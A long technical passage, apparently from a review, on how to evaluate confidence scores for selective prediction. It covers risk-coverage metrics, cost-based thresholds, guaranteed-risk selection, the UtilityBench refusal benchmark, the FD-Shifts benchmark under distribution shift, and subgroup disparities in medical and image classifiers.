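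A better argument for the AURC comes from uses in which the number of accepted cases is fixed. Suppose a team uses a classifier to label photographs and continues until it has accepted 10,000 labels. With a stricter threshold it has to process more photographs, but the number of wrong labels is still 10,000 times the selective risk. If the team hasn't chosen a threshold, an average of selective risk makes sense. A hospital instead has a fixed number of arriving patients. Each silent failure is one more patient with an undetected wrong diagnosis, and an average of generalized risk measures how common these failures are among all patients.

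A user who accepts only the most confident predictions also has reason to weight confident errors heavily. If a clinic automates only the most confident tenth of its readings, the AURC suits it better than the AUGRC because it gives that tenth 33% of the total weight, compared with 19% for the AUGRC. But the AURC still gives two thirds of its weight to readings the clinic would never automate, so the error rate at 10% coverage would be a much better guide.

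Confident errors can also be worse because they mislead people more, but only if the user sees the score. In that case, the Brier score penalises them according to the stated probability. If the user sees only that the system accepted the prediction, a confident error looks the same as any other accepted error.

Neither area accounts for some errors being worse than others. *UtilityBench* (2026) shows that two systems can have the same selective risk at every coverage even though one makes much worse errors.

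### Coverages nobody will use

Both areas include coverages at which no one would run the system. The table compares the original score with the competing score over different ranges of coverage, using the unweighted average of the risk at each coverage.

| Coverages included | Original, selective risk | Rival, selective risk | Original, generalized risk | Rival, generalized risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
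| 0.1 to 1.0 | 0.187 | 0.146 | 0.120 | 0.120 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.157 | 0 | 0.060 | 0 |
| 0.7 to 1.0 | 0.229 | 0.324 | 0.200 | 0.275 |

Over the full range, the rival has the better AURC, and the two have the same AUGRC. A hospital that plans to accept at least 70% of cases should choose the original, which does better on both kinds of risk when the average covers only that range.

Leaving out low coverages also settles much of the dispute over confident errors. If the average starts at 70% coverage, the system accepts every error in the top 70% of the ranking at every coverage included, so an error at rank 1 counts exactly as much as one in the middle of the ranking, under either kind of risk. Jaeger and colleagues allowed for such a restriction when they recommended the AURC. A simpler option is to report a few points on the curve. *ShiftGuard* reports the selective risk at 50%, 70%, 80%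 and 90% coverage alongside the AURC.

Researchers have to choose the range of coverages before seeing the results, so that they can't pick one that favours a new method, and they have to report it in the paper. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) tried to reproduce a comparison of two confidence signals for language models, but the original study didn't state which coverages its AURC included. The reproduction therefore calculated the area both over the full curve and only up to 73.7% coverage. Using the shorter range narrowed the difference between the signals but didn't reverse it.

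The original study also reported an AURC of 0.068 for a perfect ranking at 63% accuracy. The reproduction found that a curve ending at 73.7% coverage would give about 0.01. The formula for the full curve gives 0.079, so the published figure fits neither range. If authors state the coverage range and the integration rule along with the accuracy, readers can check the perfect-ranking value themselves.

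## Choosing a threshold when errors and abstentions have costs

Once a hospital has chosen a threshold, the evaluator should measure what happens there instead of averaging over coverages.

### Measures at a working point

A hospital whose radiologists have time to read 10% of scans needs to know the selective risk at 90% coverage, while a laboratory with an error limit needs to know the coverage it can achieve within that limit.

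Some operators have to catch a certain share of errors. Suppose a regulator requires that 95% of misread scans reach a radiologist. The hospital then wants to know the false-alarm rate at that detection rate, meaning the share of correct readings that the radiologist must also check. This rate does not measure how many errors the classifier makes. Catching 95% of errors leaves 5 silent failures if there are 100 errors and 50 if there are 1,000, so the evaluator should report accuracy too.

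These rates can be misread because their meaning depends on whether correct predictions or errors count as the positive case, so authors need to state which they use. Jaeger and colleagues count correct predictions as positive. Their sensitivity is therefore the share of correct predictions that the system accepts, and their false-positive rate is the share of errors that it accepts. Their false-positive rate at 95% sensitivity is the share of errors accepted when the system accepts 95% of correct predictions. If errors were the positive case, the same metric would be the share of correct predictions withheld when the system catches 95% of errors.

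### When the better average is the worse choice

Suppose two scores, X and Y, rank the same 1,000 predictions, of which 100 are wrong. In X's ranking, 20 errors are spread evenly over the top 200 predictions, the next 700 have none, and the other 80 errors are spread evenly over the last 100. In Y's ranking, the top 600 predictions have no errors, and all 100 errors are spread evenly over the last 400.

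| Measure | X | Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AURC | 0.056 | 0.023 |
| AUGRC | 0.022 | 0.020 |
| Selective risk at 50% coverage | 4.0% | 0% |
| Selective risk at 90% coverage | 2.2% | 8.3% |
| Coverage with risk of at most 2% | Practically none | 65% |
| Coverage with risk of at most 3% | 91% | 68% |
| False alarms when catching 80% of errors | 2% | 27% |
| False alarms when catching 95% of errors | 95% | 32% |

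Y is better on both averages, but the risk-coverage curves cross at 68% coverage. X has the lower risk from there until the curves meet again at full coverage. At 90% coverage, the hospital would have 20 silent failures with X and 75 with Y.

A laboratory with a 3% error limit should also choose X, but with a 2% limit it should choose Y, because X can accept almost nothing at that limit. When curves cross, a small change in the requirement can reverse the choice, so it helps to measure performance slightly above and below the planned working point too.

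### A threshold with a guaranteed error rate

A laboratory that picks its threshold on a labelled sample may get a higher error rate in use than it saw in the sample, simply by chance. The procedure of Geifman and El-Yaniv, called selection with guaranteed risk, allows for this. The user specifies a target risk r* and a small probability δ. The procedure looks for the threshold with the largest coverage that satisfies

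P(true selective risk > r*) < δ

where the probability refers to the random draw of the labelled sample. It works as follows:

1. Sort the m labelled cases by confidence.
2. Try a threshold in the middle of the range still under consideration, and count the n accepted cases and the k errors among them.
3. Calculate an upper bound b on the true error rate, by solving Σ (n choose j) · b^j · (1 − b)^(n − j) = δ / ⌈log₂ m⌉, with the sum running from j = 0 to k.
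4. If b is below r*, try a lower threshold next, and otherwise a higher one. Stop after ⌈log₂ m⌉ rounds.

The left side of the equation is the probability of seeing k errors or fewer if the true error rate were b. Dividing δ by the number of rounds is necessary because each threshold tried is another chance for a risky one to look safe. With 5,000 labelled cases and δ = 0.001, there are 13 rounds. A threshold then needs at least 943 accepted cases, with no errors among them, for the bound to fall to 1%, so strict limits require large samples.

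The search can miss the largest coverage that meets the target, because halving the range works only if risk rises steadily with coverage, which it often doesn't. In the ten-prediction example, the observed risk is within a 15% limit for the top two predictions, above it for the top three to six, and within it again for the top seven. A search that starts in the middle would select only the top two. The search can also end without reaching the target, so the procedure returns the bound along with the threshold.

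On CIFAR-100, with a target error rate of 15% and δ = 0.001, Geifman and El-Yaniv measured an error rate of 13.3% and a coverage of 67.5% on separate test images. With a target of 2%, the error rate was 1.9% and coverage fell to 21%. The test error rate stayed below the bound at all six targets they tried.

However, the published bounds are too low for δ = 0.001. At the 15% target, the labelled sample had about 446 errors among 3,273 accepted images, and the paper gives a bound of 14.98%. The formula gives about 16%, which misses the target. A bound of 14.98% corresponds to a δ of about 0.016, even if the procedure had tried only one threshold. The successful test doesn't show that the bounds are correct, because a single random split would very probably also succeed under a much weaker guarantee. Anyone who needs 99.9% confidence would need to recalculate the bound.

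Jaeger and colleagues used this procedure in the test mentioned earlier, where a 15% error limit held on ordinary images but not on corrupted ones. They applied it to ConfidNet's scores on CIFAR-100 with several values of δ. The less strict thresholds, chosen with a larger δ, failed first. In their benchmark, ConfidNet's classifier was right on only 44.9% of the corrupted images on average, so even a perfect ranking could accept at most 53% of them without exceeding the limit.

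A smaller δ gives some extra protection against an unlucky sample, but not against a change in the images themselves. The same limitation applies to *SIFT* (2026), which uses the procedure to decide when a detector that checks language models' written reasoning should withhold its verdict. Its guarantee is also weaker than the original procedure's, because it holds only as the sample size approaches infinity.

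The two earlier measures each fix either risk or coverage. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) fixes both by letting the classifier answer with a set of possible classes instead of one. In its CIFAR-10 tests with a target coverage of 70%, every method it compared stayed within the risk limit. Answering with a set helps users who can work with an answer such as "cat or dog", but a system that has to act on one class must still trade risk against coverage.

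### A robot monitor tested with and without a threshold

The choice of threshold can also change which method looks best. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) studied monitors that raise an alarm when a robot arm makes a mistake, such as putting a cup in the wrong place. The monitors learn only from successful demonstrations. One new score, TPC, compares the objects' paths and their movement relative to each other with those in the demonstrations. The other, GnnT, uses a neural network to predict where the objects will go next and measures the prediction error.

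The first part of the tests measured how well the scores separated failures from normal steps, without a preset threshold. The second used thresholds set on held-out successful demonstrations, as an operator without failure examples would have to do. The table gives the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how well alarms match actual failures and is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for chance. The "best threshold" columns use the threshold that gives the highest coefficient on the test data.

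| Method | BotFails, best threshold | BotFails, threshold set beforehand | Watchdog, best threshold | Watchdog, threshold set beforehand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TPC | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| GnnT | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Strongest earlier method | 0.32 (AP-RMS) | 0.22 (FIDeL) | 0.34 (AP-Fréchet) | 0.33 (logpZO) |

TPC performs best in all four columns, but fixing the threshold beforehand changes which earlier method is strongest on both data sets. A team that used the first test to choose among the earlier methods would have picked the wrong one for use with these thresholds.

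The second test's figures still don't show performance at a single setting, because they are averages over values of α, the tolerated level of false alarms, from 0.80 to 0.95. TPC, by contrast, worked best between 0.05 and 0.15. An operator would need the result at the setting they intend to use.

Rolland and colleagues also report that the false alarm rate didn't match the chosen level, α. The monitors flagged between 0.2% and 3% of normal steps at α = 0.05, and only 10% to 15% at α = 0.99. But α is meant to limit the share of episodes with a false alarm, not the share of steps. Even if every successful episode contained a false alarm, the share of flagged steps could be small. The figures therefore don't show that the calibration failed, and checking it would require counting the successful episodes that had a false alarm.

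### From costs to a threshold

An error limit or a required detection rate often comes from outside, for example from a regulator. A user who knows what errors and abstentions cost can calculate the threshold instead. The basic result is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who published on character recognition with a reject option in 1957. Suppose a correct prediction costs nothing, an error costs 1 and withholding a prediction costs d. If the prediction is right with probability p, accepting it costs 1 − p on average. Accepting is therefore at least as good as withholding when 1 − p ≤ d, or

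p ≥ 1 − d

For the small loans in the earlier bank example, d was 50/200, or 0.25, so the threshold was 0.75. The rule can also be used to infer relative costs from a threshold. Anyone who accepts predictions only at a probability of 0.9 or more is implicitly treating one error as being as bad as ten abstentions. Both uses require calibrated scores.

A threshold of 0.9 can be stricter than a 10% error limit. If calibrated scores are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, accepting only scores of 0.9 or more gives 20% coverage and an error rate of 5%, because the accepted scores average 0.95. A 10% error limit would allow a threshold of 0.8, with 40% coverage. A laboratory with a 10% error limit that mistakenly applied Chow's rule and set the threshold at 0.9 would lose half of its coverage.

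*UtilityBench*, a test of language models, also gives credit for being right. A correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses L points, and refusing a question that the model could have answered loses C points. The expected value of answering is

p − (1 − p) · L = (1 + L) · p − L

Refusing is worth −C. The model should therefore answer when (1 + L) · p − L ≥ −C, which means

p ≥ (L − C) / (1 + L)

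If a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses 9 and a refusal loses nothing, the threshold is 9/10, or 0.9. If a refusal loses 2 points, the threshold falls to 7/10, or 0.7. This is Chow's rule with a different zero point. An error scores 1 + L points less than a correct answer and a refusal scores 1 + C less, so d is (1 + C)/(1 + L). When a refusal loses at least as many points as an error, the threshold is zero or negative and the model should always guess.

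The refusal cost can represent a shortage of reviewers. Suppose a support team can handle 100 refused questions a day. The best policy refuses the questions where refusal helps most, until the team has no capacity left. *UtilityBench* proves that this quota is equivalent to a fixed cost per refusal, set to the benefit of being able to review one more question. The hospital with limited reading time and the bank with a fee per review are therefore solving closely related problems, although the hospital may not know its refusal cost until it has seen the cases.

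The rule assumes that the question has an answer. Some questions don't, for instance because they omit necessary information, and refusing them earns 1 point in *UtilityBench*. Let a be the probability that the question is answerable, and let q be the overall probability that the model's answer is right. The same comparison then gives

q ≥ 1 − a · (1 + C) / (1 + L)

With L = 9 and C = 2, the threshold is 0.7 when a = 1 and 0.73 when a = 0.9. When a = 0.5, the threshold is 0.85, and the model should refuse because the probability that its answer is right can't exceed a, the probability that the question is answerable.

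### Errors that differ only in cost

*UtilityBench* contains 15,000 questions, each with its own error cost. From groups of four questions, language models chose the one where a wrong answer would do the most harm and the one where it would do the least. A statistical model turned these choices into costs from 0.07 to 105 points, with a median of 2 and a mean of 5.1.

The paper proves that AURC can't distinguish between systems whose errors differ only in cost, since AURC depends only on the ranks at which errors occur.

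For example, suppose two systems each answer ten questions and make errors at ranks 3 and 8. One error loses 1 point and the other loses 20. The first system makes the 1-point error at rank 3, and the second makes the 20-point error at that rank. Their AURCs are equal, but the second system would deliver the 20-point error at more thresholds. Its average utility over thresholds is lower by (8 − 3) · (20 − 1) / 10², or 0.95 points per question.

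The same argument applies to any measure that counts every error as 1. The AUGRC can use error costs instead, if someone supplies them, but it does not count the benefit of correct answers or appropriate refusals. Ignoring the benefit of correct answers can produce strange rankings. *UtilityBench* compares two questions. The model answers the first correctly 10% of the time, and an error costs 0.1. It answers the second correctly 90% of the time, and an error costs 1. The expected error costs are 0.09 and 0.10, so a measure based only on error costs would rank the first question ahead of the second, even though the model gets the first wrong 90% of the time.

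### Twenty language models compared

The benchmark's main measure, UtilityAUC, averages utility over all thresholds and rescales it so that the worst possible result is 0 and the best is 1. In a comparison of 20 models with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, Gemini 3.6 Flash came first. GPT-5.6 Sol answered more of the answerable questions correctly but came fourteenth. The shares of wrong answers and unneeded refusals in the table are derived from the published answer rates.

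| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answerable questions: correct | 75.0% | 61.7% |
| Answerable questions: wrong | 22.3% | 15.6% |
| Answerable questions: refused | 2.7% | 22.7% |
| Questions that require refusal: refused | 62.4% | 91.9% |
| Questions that require refusal: answered | 37.6% | 8.1% |
| UtilityAUC | 0.730 | 0.823 |

This result depends heavily on the fact that half of the benchmark's questions require refusal. If every error carried the mean penalty of 5.1 points, Sol would do better than Gemini on answerable questions, averaging −0.45 points to Gemini's −0.63, but worse on questions that require refusal, averaging −1.30 to Gemini's +0.50. By this rough calculation, Sol would be the better choice wherever fewer than about 9% of questions require refusal.

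Gemini's lead also does not depend on giving errors different costs. It still leads, 76.8% to 68.7%, when accuracy on answerable questions and accuracy on questions that require refusal are simply averaged. Across all 20 models, this average and UtilityAUC give similar rankings (rank correlation 0.88). The comparison therefore shows convincingly that accuracy on answerable questions is not enough, but it gives only limited evidence that item-specific costs change which model to choose.

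The costs are uncertain. On 1,500 questions, the language models' ranking of costs correlated at 0.71 with that of 25 master's and doctoral students. This is fair agreement about which errors are worse, but neither group had to bear the consequences. The comparisons also determine only the ratios between costs. The researchers chose a median of 2 points, partly because people often weigh losses about twice as heavily as gains. The refusal cost C is also 2 in the main comparison, so for a question of median cost that is known to be answerable, the optimal threshold is zero and a model should guess however unsure it is. Doubling all the error costs would preserve these ratios but raise that threshold to 0.4.

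The researchers tested other refusal costs between 0 and 64. The ranking changed little between 0.5 and 4, began to shift noticeably at 8, and had changed substantially by 16. Sol gained as the refusal cost rose. A company with an overloaded support team could therefore reasonably prefer a different model.

The models could not apply the decision rule because the prompt did not state the costs. It only asked them to answer if they had enough information and were confident, and otherwise to refuse. In a test of four models, adding this instruction raised UtilityAUC by 0.07 to 0.13, about as much as the 0.09 gap between Gemini and Sol. The comparison therefore measures how cautious each model is under one prompt, which a user can change.

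The main comparison also provides little evidence about confidence scores, because the only score it used was 1 for an answer and 0 for a refusal. All of a model's answers were therefore tied, and UtilityAUC averaged over their possible orders. In a separate test on 3,000 questions, the researchers asked five models to state their confidence as a percentage and ranked the responses by that number. This raised UtilityAUC by 0.03 to 0.07 compared with the 0-or-1 score for the same responses.

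## Choosing which failures the test contains

Half of the questions in *UtilityBench* require refusal, and that proportion strongly influenced which language model ranked first. Results for image classifiers also depend on the test set, which can include ordinary hard cases, known objects in unfamiliar conditions, or types of objects absent from the training data. A confidence score that detects one kind of error may miss another.

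### Where wrong predictions come from

Jaeger and colleagues distinguish three sources of error. The first is failure on familiar data (new cases from the same source as the training data), which happens when an image lacks the necessary evidence or the model fits the data poorly. The other two are covariate shift and new-class shift. Covariate shift includes blur and noise, a hospital with a different scanner, and unseen subclasses, such as a dog breed missing from the training photographs of dogs. In new-class shift, the unknown object may appear in a familiar kind of picture (a "near" outlier) or in a completely different kind (a "far" outlier), such as a house number shown to a classifier of animals. Jaeger and colleagues find the word "near" misleading because images of an unseen breed or from a new scanner are even closer to the training data, and papers on outlier detection don't test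 these cases.

Different scores respond to different signs of failure. For a hypothetical classifier trained only on cats and dogs, the table compares the softmax baseline with the maximum logit, the network's largest output before the softmax.

| Image | Raw output for "dog" | Raw output for "cat" | Softmax baseline | Maximum logit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A typical dog | 12 | 0 | 1.00 | 12 |
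| A dog that resembles a cat | 12 | 10 | 0.88 | 12 |
| A frog | 6 | 0 | 0.998 | 6 |

The softmax baseline gives its lowest score to the cat-like dog, which is the animal most likely to cause an error on familiar data, but it would accept the frog. The maximum logit gives the frog the lowest score but doesn't distinguish the two dogs. A score based on distance to the training images tends to be low for an unseen breed of dog, even when the classifier correctly labels it "dog".

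### The FD-Shifts benchmark

Jaeger and colleagues built FD-Shifts, a benchmark that tests scores from all four research traditions against all three sources of error. It uses six main data sets, each with a familiar test set and some of the shifts below, for a total of 23 tests.

| Training data | Covariate shift | New classes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SVHN (house numbers) | None | Four held-out digits; three other image collections |
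| CIFAR-10 | 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths | Three other image collections |
| CIFAR-100 | The same corruptions; unseen subclasses of broader categories | Three other image collections |
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras) | New camera locations | 40% of the classes held out |
| CAMELYON (tissue images) | A new hospital | None |
| BREEDS (ImageNet photographs in 13 broad categories) | Unseen subclasses | None |

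The benchmark covers 12 scores on convolutional networks and nine on a vision transformer. Both sets include the softmax baseline, the entropy of the softmax output, the maximum logit and several scores based on Monte Carlo dropout with 50 runs per image. The convolutional set also includes ConfidNet, Deep Gamblers and a learned confidence score by DeVries and Taylor, none of which were tested on the transformer. Only the transformer set includes the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from the average features of the nearest class, allowing for how widely the features vary. The benchmark therefore can't show whether ConfidNet would beat the Mahalanobis distance on the same network.

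The results are averages over five training runs, except for the convolutional networks, which had ten runs on CAMELYON, where results varied a lot, and two on BREEDS. Jaeger and colleagues chose training settings using familiar validation images, as a developer would have to do before knowing which shifts will occur.

The table gives the AURC, multiplied by 1,000, for some of the tests with convolutional networks. Lower is better.

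| Test | Softmax baseline | Monte Carlo dropout, highest averaged probability | ConfidNet | Deep Gamblers score | Maximum logit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| iWildCam, familiar | 62.3 | 52.6 | 143 | 101 | 90.2 |
| iWildCam, new cameras | 69.5 | 65.9 | 144 | 88.8 | 87.8 |
| CAMELYON, familiar | 10.1 | 6.93 | 5.04 | 4.08 | 10.1 |
| CAMELYON, new hospital | 143 | 151 | 132 | 218 | 143 |
| BREEDS, unseen subclasses | 175 | 173 | 176 | 185 | 188 |
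| CIFAR-100, new classes from TinyImageNet | 321 | 318 | 285 | 291 | 270 |

These figures can be compared within a row but not between rows, because AURC depends on how many predictions are wrong. For example, when house numbers served as new classes for CIFAR-100, only about a fifth of the predictions were correct. Even a perfect ranking would have had an AURC of about 470 in that test, and the softmax baseline had 533.

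ConfidNet did well on the small photographs for which Corbière and colleagues had developed it, but its AURC on familiar iWildCam images was more than twice that of the softmax baseline. The classifiers were almost equally accurate (76.0% and 76.2%), so the difference came from how the confidence scores ranked the predictions. Shorter training may explain some of the difference, since ConfidNet's confidence network trained for five passes through the iWildCam images, plus three for fine-tuning, compared with 200 and 20 on CIFAR.

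The Deep Gamblers score ranked first of 12 scores on CAMELYON images from the original hospitals but tenth on images from the new hospital. A developer with only the original hospitals' data would have had good reason to choose it.

For the transformer, the main contrast is between the softmax baseline and the Mahalanobis distance.

| Test | Softmax baseline | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis distance |
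| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100, familiar | 14.2 | 23.5 | 21.4 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 69.0 | 79.0 | 83.4 |
| CIFAR-100, unseen subclasses | 70.0 | 86.1 | 158 |
| BREEDS, unseen subclasses | 105 | 120 | 159 |
| CIFAR-100, new classes from CIFAR-10 | 238 | 226 | 219 |
| SVHN, held-out digits | 147 | 146 | 124 |
| iWildCam, held-out classes | 267 | 271 | 360 |

The Mahalanobis distance does better than the softmax baseline on held-out digits (124 against 147, where lower is better) but much worse on the unseen subclasses of BREEDS (159 against 105). On the unseen subclasses of CIFAR-100, its failure AUROC was 57.6%, not far above chance, compared with 81.8% for the baseline. Jaeger and colleagues write that, on new classes similar to the training classes, it was the best confidence score for the transformer only for SVHN. In their own rankings, however, it comes first in three of the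 four such tests and last in the fourth, iWildCam.

The transformer behind the BREEDS result was pretrained on ImageNet, the collection from which BREEDS comes, so its pretraining data probably included the "unseen" subclasses. An evaluator who wants unseen subclasses has to check the pretraining data as well as the training set.

Sometimes the classifier itself fails under shift. On familiar CAMELYON images, the transformer had a slightly better AURC with Monte Carlo dropout than with the softmax baseline (0.05 against 0.09), but at the new hospital its AURC with dropout was much worse (304 against 62.5). Jaeger and colleagues had trained the dropout version with a learning rate three times as high, which they chose using the familiar validation images. Both versions classified 99.6% of familiar images correctly, but at the new hospital the dropout version classified only 60.5% correctly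 and the other 83.4%. The comparison can't show whether dropout or the learning rate caused this difference, but neither effect was visible in the results on familiar images.

Theory didn't predict which measures would do best either. Researchers often divide uncertainty into a part caused by ambiguous data and a part caused by the model's own ignorance. A measure of ignorance, such as how much the dropout runs disagree, should then do best on new classes, but Jaeger and colleagues found no such pattern. With the convolutional network on held-out iWildCam classes, the measure of disagreement had a worse AURC (218) than the measure meant for ambiguous data (175).

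### What "no method beat the baseline" covers

Jaeger and colleagues conclude that none of the published methods they tested consistently beats the softmax baseline across a realistic range of failure sources. However, ConfidNet beat the baseline on both CAMELYON tests, and the outlier scores usually beat it on far new classes.

The conclusion also counts two scores as softmax baselines, the ordinary one and the highest class probability after averaging over Monte Carlo dropout runs. With convolutional networks, the ordinary baseline did not rank first in any of the 23 tests. The dropout version ranked among the top three in ten of the 12 tests on familiar or covariate-shifted data, but it needs 50 runs per image. For users who can run the network only once per image, the benchmark supports the weaker claim that the ordinary baseline is seldom far behind and no alternative is reliably better.

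All the methods date from 2022 or earlier. The convolutional networks were small even then, as Jaeger and colleagues acknowledge, and every task was image classification. Traub and colleagues reran the benchmark in 2024 to compare metrics, using the same set-up and adding only temperature-scaled scores. They left newer selective classification methods to future work, so the rerun doesn't show whether the conclusion holds for them.

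### Chest X-rays at home and away

*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* tests scores under a shift that a hospital would face. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States. They tested both models on X-rays of other patients from the same hospital, 720 X-rays from Stanford and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each model decided whether to flag each of 12 findings, such as an enlarged heart, which gave 303,768 decisions per model.

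The researchers compared three scores. The first, the margin, is how far the model's output lies from the threshold for flagging a finding. The second is the agreement between the model's outputs for an X-ray and for its mirror image. The third uses a saliency map, a heat map of the image regions that influenced the decision. It is the share of the heat inside the chest divided by the chest's share of the picture. The idea is that a model that relies on regions outside the chest is more likely to be wrong.

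The table shows the convolutional network's results for flagged findings. The last column gives the change in failure AUROC when the researchers added the saliency score to a detector that combined the other two scores. They fitted all weights at the home hospital.

| Hospital | Flags that were wrong | Failure AUROC, margin | Failure AUROC, saliency | Change from adding saliency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
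| NIH (home) | 64% | 0.646 | 0.484 | +0.002 |
| Stanford | 47% | 0.607 | 0.487 | −0.009 |
| Hanoi | 57% | 0.685 | 0.618 | −0.023 |

The margin remained modestly useful in Hanoi, where keeping only the half of the flags with the largest margins lowered the share of wrong flags from 57% to 42%. Although the saliency score was useless at the home hospital and informative in Hanoi, adding it made the combined detector worse in Hanoi. At the home hospital, among flags alike on the other two scores, those with heat maps concentrated on the chest were slightly more often wrong, so the detector learned to rate them as less reliable. In Hanoi, such flags were less often wrong. The saliency score would have looked harmless in a test at the home hospital and promising in a test in Hanoi alone.

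Much of the reversal probably came from the mix of findings. Within a single finding, the saliency score was close to chance at both places, with a median failure AUROC of 0.51 at home and 0.53 in Hanoi. If many of a hospital's flags are for findings that produce concentrated heat maps and are usually flagged correctly, pooling all findings makes the score look informative, even if it can't separate right flags from wrong ones within any single finding.

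The thresholds for flagging transferred much worse than the rankings. At its original hospital, the convolutional network detected 42% of cases of edema (fluid in the lungs). At Stanford it detected fewer than 1% with the same threshold, although it still ranked patients with edema well above those without (AUROC 0.83). An evaluator who measures only ranking at the new hospital would miss this failure.

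A change of hospital can also change the labels. Software extracted the NIH labels from written reports, while panels of radiologists agreed on the others. The network's ordinary AUROC rose in Hanoi, from 0.829 to 0.893 on the same ten findings, and the researchers suspect that cleaner labels are the reason. Some of the difference between hospitals may therefore come from the labels rather than from patients or scanners. Separating these effects would require labelling a sample from each hospital in the same way.

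### Groups that an average hides

A score can also fail on part of the familiar data while the overall figures improve. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) explains this with a signed confidence, positive for right predictions and negative for wrong ones. Suppose this value follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in each of two groups, centred on −0.5 for a small group with 5% of the cases and on 1.5 for everyone else. The system withholds every prediction whose confidence, ignoring its sign, is below 1.

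| Group | Accuracy at full coverage | Accuracy after withholding | Coverage after withholding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small group | 31% | 18% | 38% |
| Everyone else | 93% | 99% | 70% |
| All cases | 90% | 97% | 68% |

Withholding uncertain predictions can raise average accuracy while giving a small group fewer and less accurate answers. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of symmetric distributions that includes the bell curve, withholding these predictions steadily raises a group's accuracy if it is at least 50% at full coverage, and steadily lowers it otherwise.

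Researchers tested five data sets where earlier work had found that models rely on misleading shortcuts. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, models learn to use gender as a clue to hair colour. The group with the lowest accuracy started below 50%, and its accuracy fell further as the system withheld more predictions.

In MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, lowering average coverage from 100% to 50% raised accuracy in every group, but by different amounts. Accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group, a 29% reduction in the error rate, and from 77% to 95% in the next worst, a 78% reduction.

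A gap between groups could widen just because they started from different error rates, so Jones and colleagues built a reference. At each threshold, it accepts the same numbers of right and wrong predictions as the real system but picks them at random, regardless of group. The real systems did substantially worse than this reference for the worst group. Monte Carlo dropout gave similar results.

The worst group can include the patients for whom a correct reading matters most. For example, patients with fluid around a lung often have a chest tube, and a model can learn to recognise the tube instead of the fluid. It then fails on patients who have fluid but no tube, some of whom nobody has diagnosed or treated yet.

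Training can reduce the problem. When Jones and colleagues trained models to minimise the loss of the worst-off group, accuracy became similar across groups at full coverage, and withholding predictions then helped every group. This requires knowing each training example's group, which developers often don't. The researchers chose data with known shortcuts, so their results don't show how common the problem is elsewhere. An evaluator can check for it by plotting a risk-coverage curve for each group, with the thresholds set on all cases together, as they would be in use.

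### Rare conditions in intensive care

Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) report in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* that withholding uncertain predictions can worsen performance. They studied models that predict 25 medical conditions from intensive-care records and chest X-rays. Their main model, MedFuse, combines both sources and had an AUROC of 0.739. This fell to 0.705 when they recalculated it on the accepted patients at each threshold and averaged the results. The area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.449 to 0.396.

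These figures don't show that the accepted predictions contained more errors. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a condition. A model gives 900 patients a probability of 1%, and nine of them have the condition. It gives the other 100 patients a probability of 41%, and 41 of them have it. The model predicts "no condition" for everyone, so 5% of its predictions are wrong. If the system withholds the 100 uncertain predictions and refers those patients to a doctor, only 1% of the accepted predictions are wrong. The referrals are appropriate, since they include 41 of the 50 patients with the condition. Yet the AUROC falls from 0.88 to 0.50, because all the remaining patients have the same score.

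Lechuga López and colleagues attribute the decline to poor calibration for patients who have a condition. MedFuse's average ECE was 2.1% overall, but 49.2% among patients with the condition and 8.9% among those without. This evidence is weak too, because calibration doesn't require scores to be right within a group selected by the true answer. Rarity alone can produce this pattern, since the model in the example is perfectly calibrated and the same calculation still gives 66% for patients with the condition and 3.5% for the others.

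The conditions for which this figure was high did tend to have worse results after withholding, and the same was true of two other models. But rarity could cause both, and the researchers say their experiments don't establish a mechanism. When they gave rare conditions more weight in training, the average AUROC on accepted patients rose from 0.705 to 0.764, but the overall ECE worsened from 2.1% to 4.9%. The gains for individual conditions were rarely statistically significant.

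Their advice to evaluate each condition separately is still sound. Results after withholding were stable for some conditions and close to chance for others, which an average over 25 conditions can't show. A more direct test would count, for each condition and threshold, the sick patients the system accepts and classifies as healthy. The outcome may also depend on the task. *Data-Driven Priors for Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction of Clinical Deterioration using Multimodal Data* (2026) predicts deaths in intensive care from similar data. Its method was better at withholding uncertain cases than the methods it was compared with, including within patient subgroups, though the paper cautions that this doesn't establish fairness.

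### Choosing shifts from the stated use

A sceptic could object that no list of shifts covers everything that will happen after release. The X-ray study supports this objection, since the mix of findings and errors at a new hospital is not known in advance. Jaeger and colleagues also say that guaranteeing an error rate under an unknown shift is an open problem. FD-Shifts contains blurred photographs and unseen subclasses, but it has no equivalent of, for example, a hospital starting to admit children.

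The objection rules out any claim that a score is safe under shift in general. Some choices of shifts are still better justified than others, because the intended use makes some changes much more likely. A company that sells an X-ray classifier to new hospitals knows that scanners, patients and the mix of diseases will differ, and that staff will occasionally submit the wrong body part. It can collect examples of each, and would learn very little from testing on images of house numbers.

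The stated use also helps to combine the results. At a fixed threshold, generalized risk is a share of all cases, so the overall figure is the sum of the risks in the separate tests, each weighted by how common that kind of case is:

G = w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + … + wₖGₖ

Suppose 90% of a hospital's images are familiar, 9% come from a new scanner and 1% show the wrong body part. One score lets through silent failures on 2%, 8% and 60% of these images, and another on 2.5%, 8% and 10%. The overall risks are almost equal, at 3.12% and 3.07%. If wrong body parts are rarer than this, the hospital should prefer the first score, and if they are more common, the second. (Selective risks can't be combined with these weights, because the system accepts a different share of each kind of image.)

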